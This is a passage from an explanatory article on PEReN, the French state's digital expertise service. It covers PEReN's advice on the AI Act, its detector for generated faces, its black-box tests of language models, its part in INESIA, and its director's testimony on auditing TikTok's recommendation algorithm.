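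He cited strong demand for PEReN in its first two years as evidence that the model worked. This demand showed that regulators wanted help with platforms, but PEReN had yet to find out how well its methods worked on AI models that generate text or images.

### Advice on European AI rules

Some of PEReN's early AI work was technical advice on the AI Act, a law the European Commission proposed in 2021 to ban some uses of AI and regulate others according to their risks. PEReN advised the DGE, which took part in the negotiations for France. According to an unsigned section of PEReN's 2022 report, its staff analysed remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance (by their faces, for example), and general-purpose AI, which includes large language models. In 2023 PEReN also helped the ministries agree on a French position.

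PEReN did not publish its recommendations, so its influence on the law is unknown. The DGE took part in the talks as part of its job of promoting innovation and entrepreneurship. That doesn't mean PEReN adjusted its analysis to suit the DGE, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

PEReN's work on another proposed EU law, against child sexual abuse online, included some testing. The proposal would require online services to detect abusive images, including new ones not yet in any database. PEReN analysed how well detection algorithms performed and how they would affect encrypted messages. It also built demonstrations of how someone could evade or repurpose the algorithms. This was already a form of AI evaluation, and PEReN noted that it could reuse the work on other models that recognise or classify content.

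### A detector for generated faces

In 2023 PEReN worked with VIGINUM, the state service that protects France against foreign interference online, to build a tool that detects fake profile pictures. Disinformation campaigns often need many convincing accounts, and generated faces are useful for this because they look trustworthy and do not belong to real people.

At the time, generative adversarial networks (GANs) produced the most realistic fake faces. A GAN consists of two neural networks trained together, one to create images and the other to detect fakes. Each improves in response to the other, until the first can produce believable faces.

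PEReN started from published academic methods and retrained several detection models. The finished tool estimates the probability that a GAN made a given face. PEReN explained in its 2023 report that users can choose between models because the most accurate ones need a lot of computing power, while simpler ones can process a large stream of images but make more mistakes.

An invented example shows why those mistakes matter. A social network has 100,000 accounts, of which 1,000 have generated faces.

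| Invented detector | Fakes it finds | Real photos it wrongly flags | Fake faces flagged | Real faces flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and accurate | 95% | 1% | 950 | 990 |
| Fast and simple | 80% | 5% | 800 | 4,950 |

Even the accurate detector flags more real people than fakes, because real people far outnumber fakes. An investigator could run the fast detector on everything, then run the slow one on the 5,750 faces that the fast one flags. That would leave 760 fakes and about 50 real people, but only if the two detectors made unrelated mistakes, which is an optimistic assumption. A tool like this is much more useful for choosing which accounts to examine than for deciding which to close.

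The tool can also try to identify which type of GAN produced an image. If many suspicious accounts have faces from the same type, one group may be running them all. Identifying the type is harder than spotting a fake, so accuracy is somewhat lower.

PEReN's report includes no error rates for the detector. While PEReN was working on it, diffusion models, which can create an image from a written description, became widely popular from late 2022, and PEReN expected them to replace GANs. It studied whether its detection methods would also work on images made by diffusion models, but the report does not include the result.

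### Testing commercial language models

PEReN also used its experimentation power in 2023 to test commercial large language models. Researchers had already published many sets of test questions and ways of scoring the answers. PEReN wanted to know which would be useful to an auditor who can only do black-box tests.

It collected publicly accessible data, analysed them with language-processing software, and found that the published tests varied in usefulness. It concluded that black-box audits of language models needed their own methods, test data and measures, especially when the model was part of a larger system. The report does not name the models or give scores.

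PEReN did not state the reasons, but some are easy to see. Some standard measures use the probability a model assigns to each possible next word, but a customer of a commercial chatbot may see only the finished answer. The chatbot may also combine a model with hidden instructions, a content filter and a search engine. If it gives a false answer about an election, an outsider cannot easily tell which part caused the error.

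Deffieux's idea of a shared team may have carried over to AI, but the team's methods needed more work. PEReN planned to take on a doctoral student in autumn 2024 to study how to audit language models. Ministers had raised its staff ceiling for the 2023 recruits, who had already strengthened its expertise in generative AI.

Deffieux told the TikTok inquiry that Snapchat had not made it easy for PEReN to experiment with My AI, the chatbot inside its app. Snapchat threatened legal action if anything went wrong, but nothing did. He gave no date for the test, which may have been part of the 2023 experiment. Until the law changed in May 2024, PEReN could experiment only on online platforms, and a chatbot inside a social network fit that category more easily than a standalone one.

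In his signed introductions, Deffieux kept to general aims. He wrote in the 2022 report that PEReN should apply what it knew about AI to generative models. A year later he listed tests of AI systems already in public use, analysis of open-source models and tools for detecting fake content. He said the purpose was to help regulators analyse generative AI, not to deploy it. The methods and results described above come from unsigned parts of the reports, which he may not have written.

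### INESIA

On 31 January 2025 Clara Chappaz, the junior minister for AI and digital affairs, inaugurated INESIA (Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle), the French AI evaluation and security institute. It brings together four public bodies that already existed, as LNE (2025), one of the four, explained in its announcement:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
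- Inria, PEReN's research partner on pricing algorithms
- LNE, the national testing laboratory, which had evaluated AI systems more than 1,500 times
- PEReN.

The institute's missions are to evaluate the reliability and performance of AI models, make advanced models secure, and support regulation. Two government departments lead it, the DGE and the SGDSN (Secrétariat général de la défense et de la sécurité nationale), which coordinates defence and national security. VIGINUM, PEReN's partner on the face detector, is part of the SGDSN.

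INESIA is closer to a partnership than to a new laboratory. According to Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy*, an interview with two Inria staff members, it has no legal personality, and the four bodies had been working together for over a year before the launch. The government's stated aim was to bring together the main existing national specialists, as reported in Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025). Deffieux's reasoning about PEReN was similar, although PEReN hired its own team.

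The LNE announcement does not specify each body's role or mention Deffieux, and it is unclear whether he has a personal role in the institute. PEReN's most obvious contribution is to the third mission, since it already worked for most of the regulators concerned. Its experience of testing systems without help from the companies that run them would also be useful for the first mission.

The DGE already funded PEReN, and with INESIA it also began helping to lead the institute through which PEReN would evaluate AI models. Because the DGE is responsible for helping French companies grow, it may not welcome a harsh assessment of a French model. There is no evidence that it has interfered, but INESIA's structure includes no obvious safeguard against interference.

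An early example of joint work among these bodies appeared in February 2025, when France hosted an international AI summit. ANSSI's *Développer la confiance dans l'IA à travers une approche par les risques* (2025), an analysis of the cybersecurity risks of AI, lists PEReN, Inria and LNE among its French contributors, alongside the CNIL and AMIAD, the defence ministry's AI agency. The co-signatories of the English version included German and Canadian cybersecurity agencies.

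In October 2026, Inria launched a much larger research programme, worth €13.5 million, to evaluate the safety and reliability of AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Billet : Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026). PEReN's role in it, if any, is unclear.

### Testimony to the TikTok inquiry

Deffieux's most detailed public statements on examining algorithms come from a closed hearing on 27 May 2025, where an Assemblée nationale committee investigating TikTok's psychological effects on minors questioned him under oath. The committee later published a record of the hearing, from which he had the right to remove passages. Most of the discussion concerned TikTok's machine-learning recommendation algorithm, not generative AI.

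He told the committee that PEReN's filter-bubble work on TikTok had also measured how quickly recommendations adapted when a simulated user switched subjects. He said they adapted very fast, but the published record contains no figures.

Deffieux also described several ways of learning more, each with its own difficulty.

| Method | What it could show | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users on smartphones | How recommendations respond to behaviour | Realistic teenage profiles need false identities, which PEReN has no legal right to use |
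| Taking apart the app's code | Features that hold users' attention | PEReN needs a mandate from an authority with the legal power |
| Internal data on TikTok's servers | How the company selects videos | PEReN has no access, and the data would be hard to interpret |
| A test interface for the algorithm | Answers to precise questions, from many automated requests | TikTok could change how the algorithm behaves during tests |

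He preferred the test interface. He said it was almost impossible to understand the whole algorithm from outside, partly because everything in it affects everything else. For example, when a video spreads after an influencer mentions its subject, the mention may be the cause, or the influencer may have been responding to a subject that was already spreading. But PEReN could answer a narrow question statistically if it had some access to data.

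With a test interface, the company would still know when it was being tested, a problem Deffieux had illustrated with Volkswagen in 2022. One of PEReN's doctoral students had studied whether a perfectly efficient platform could always deceive an auditor. Deffieux said this was possible in limited cases, but that a large number of audits could still reveal something. He also said PEReN had not shown that platforms were determined to lie.

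In April 2024, PEReN applied to use TikTok's research API for a project on detecting hate speech in French. TikTok asked it to show that it would not share its access with other parts of the government. More than a year later, the company was still sending questions. It also wanted PEReN to meet conditions that, in Deffieux's reading of the Digital Services Act, applied only to a special category of approved researchers.

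This was a practical drawback of putting PEReN under ministers. TikTok had some reason to be careful, since a government service was asking for data to identify unacceptable speech. An independent university might have found the same project easier. Deffieux had not taken the dispute to Arcom or the Commission because he was waiting for the decree on PEReN's research powers, which the government issued that August. He planned to renew the requests afterwards.

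The delay also limited what he could tell the committee. Its rapporteur, Laure Miller, asked whether harmful videos stayed online because TikTok was unwilling to remove them. Deffieux replied that he did not have enough evidence to say, and that the hate speech project was meant to help answer that question. He agreed that some content would have been easy to block by keyword, but said that if TikTok banned the zebra emoji, which some users use as a code for self-harm, those users would invent another code within a minute.

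Asked whether PEReN had enough resources, Deffieux said its staff of about thirty could meet regulators' current requests. PEReN sometimes turned projects down, but never one that an administration considered highly strategic. His answer was more relaxed than PEReN's repeated written requests for its own budget, but a service can have enough staff this year and still want secure funding for the next.

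Arthur Delaporte, the committee's chair, asked Deffieux for written suggestions for changing the law, which the committee could use in its report. Deffieux warned that France had little room to add duties for platforms because the Digital Services Act already sets common rules across the EU.

Deffieux testified as PEReN's director, more than four and a half years after taking the post. It is unclear whether he was still director in late 2026.
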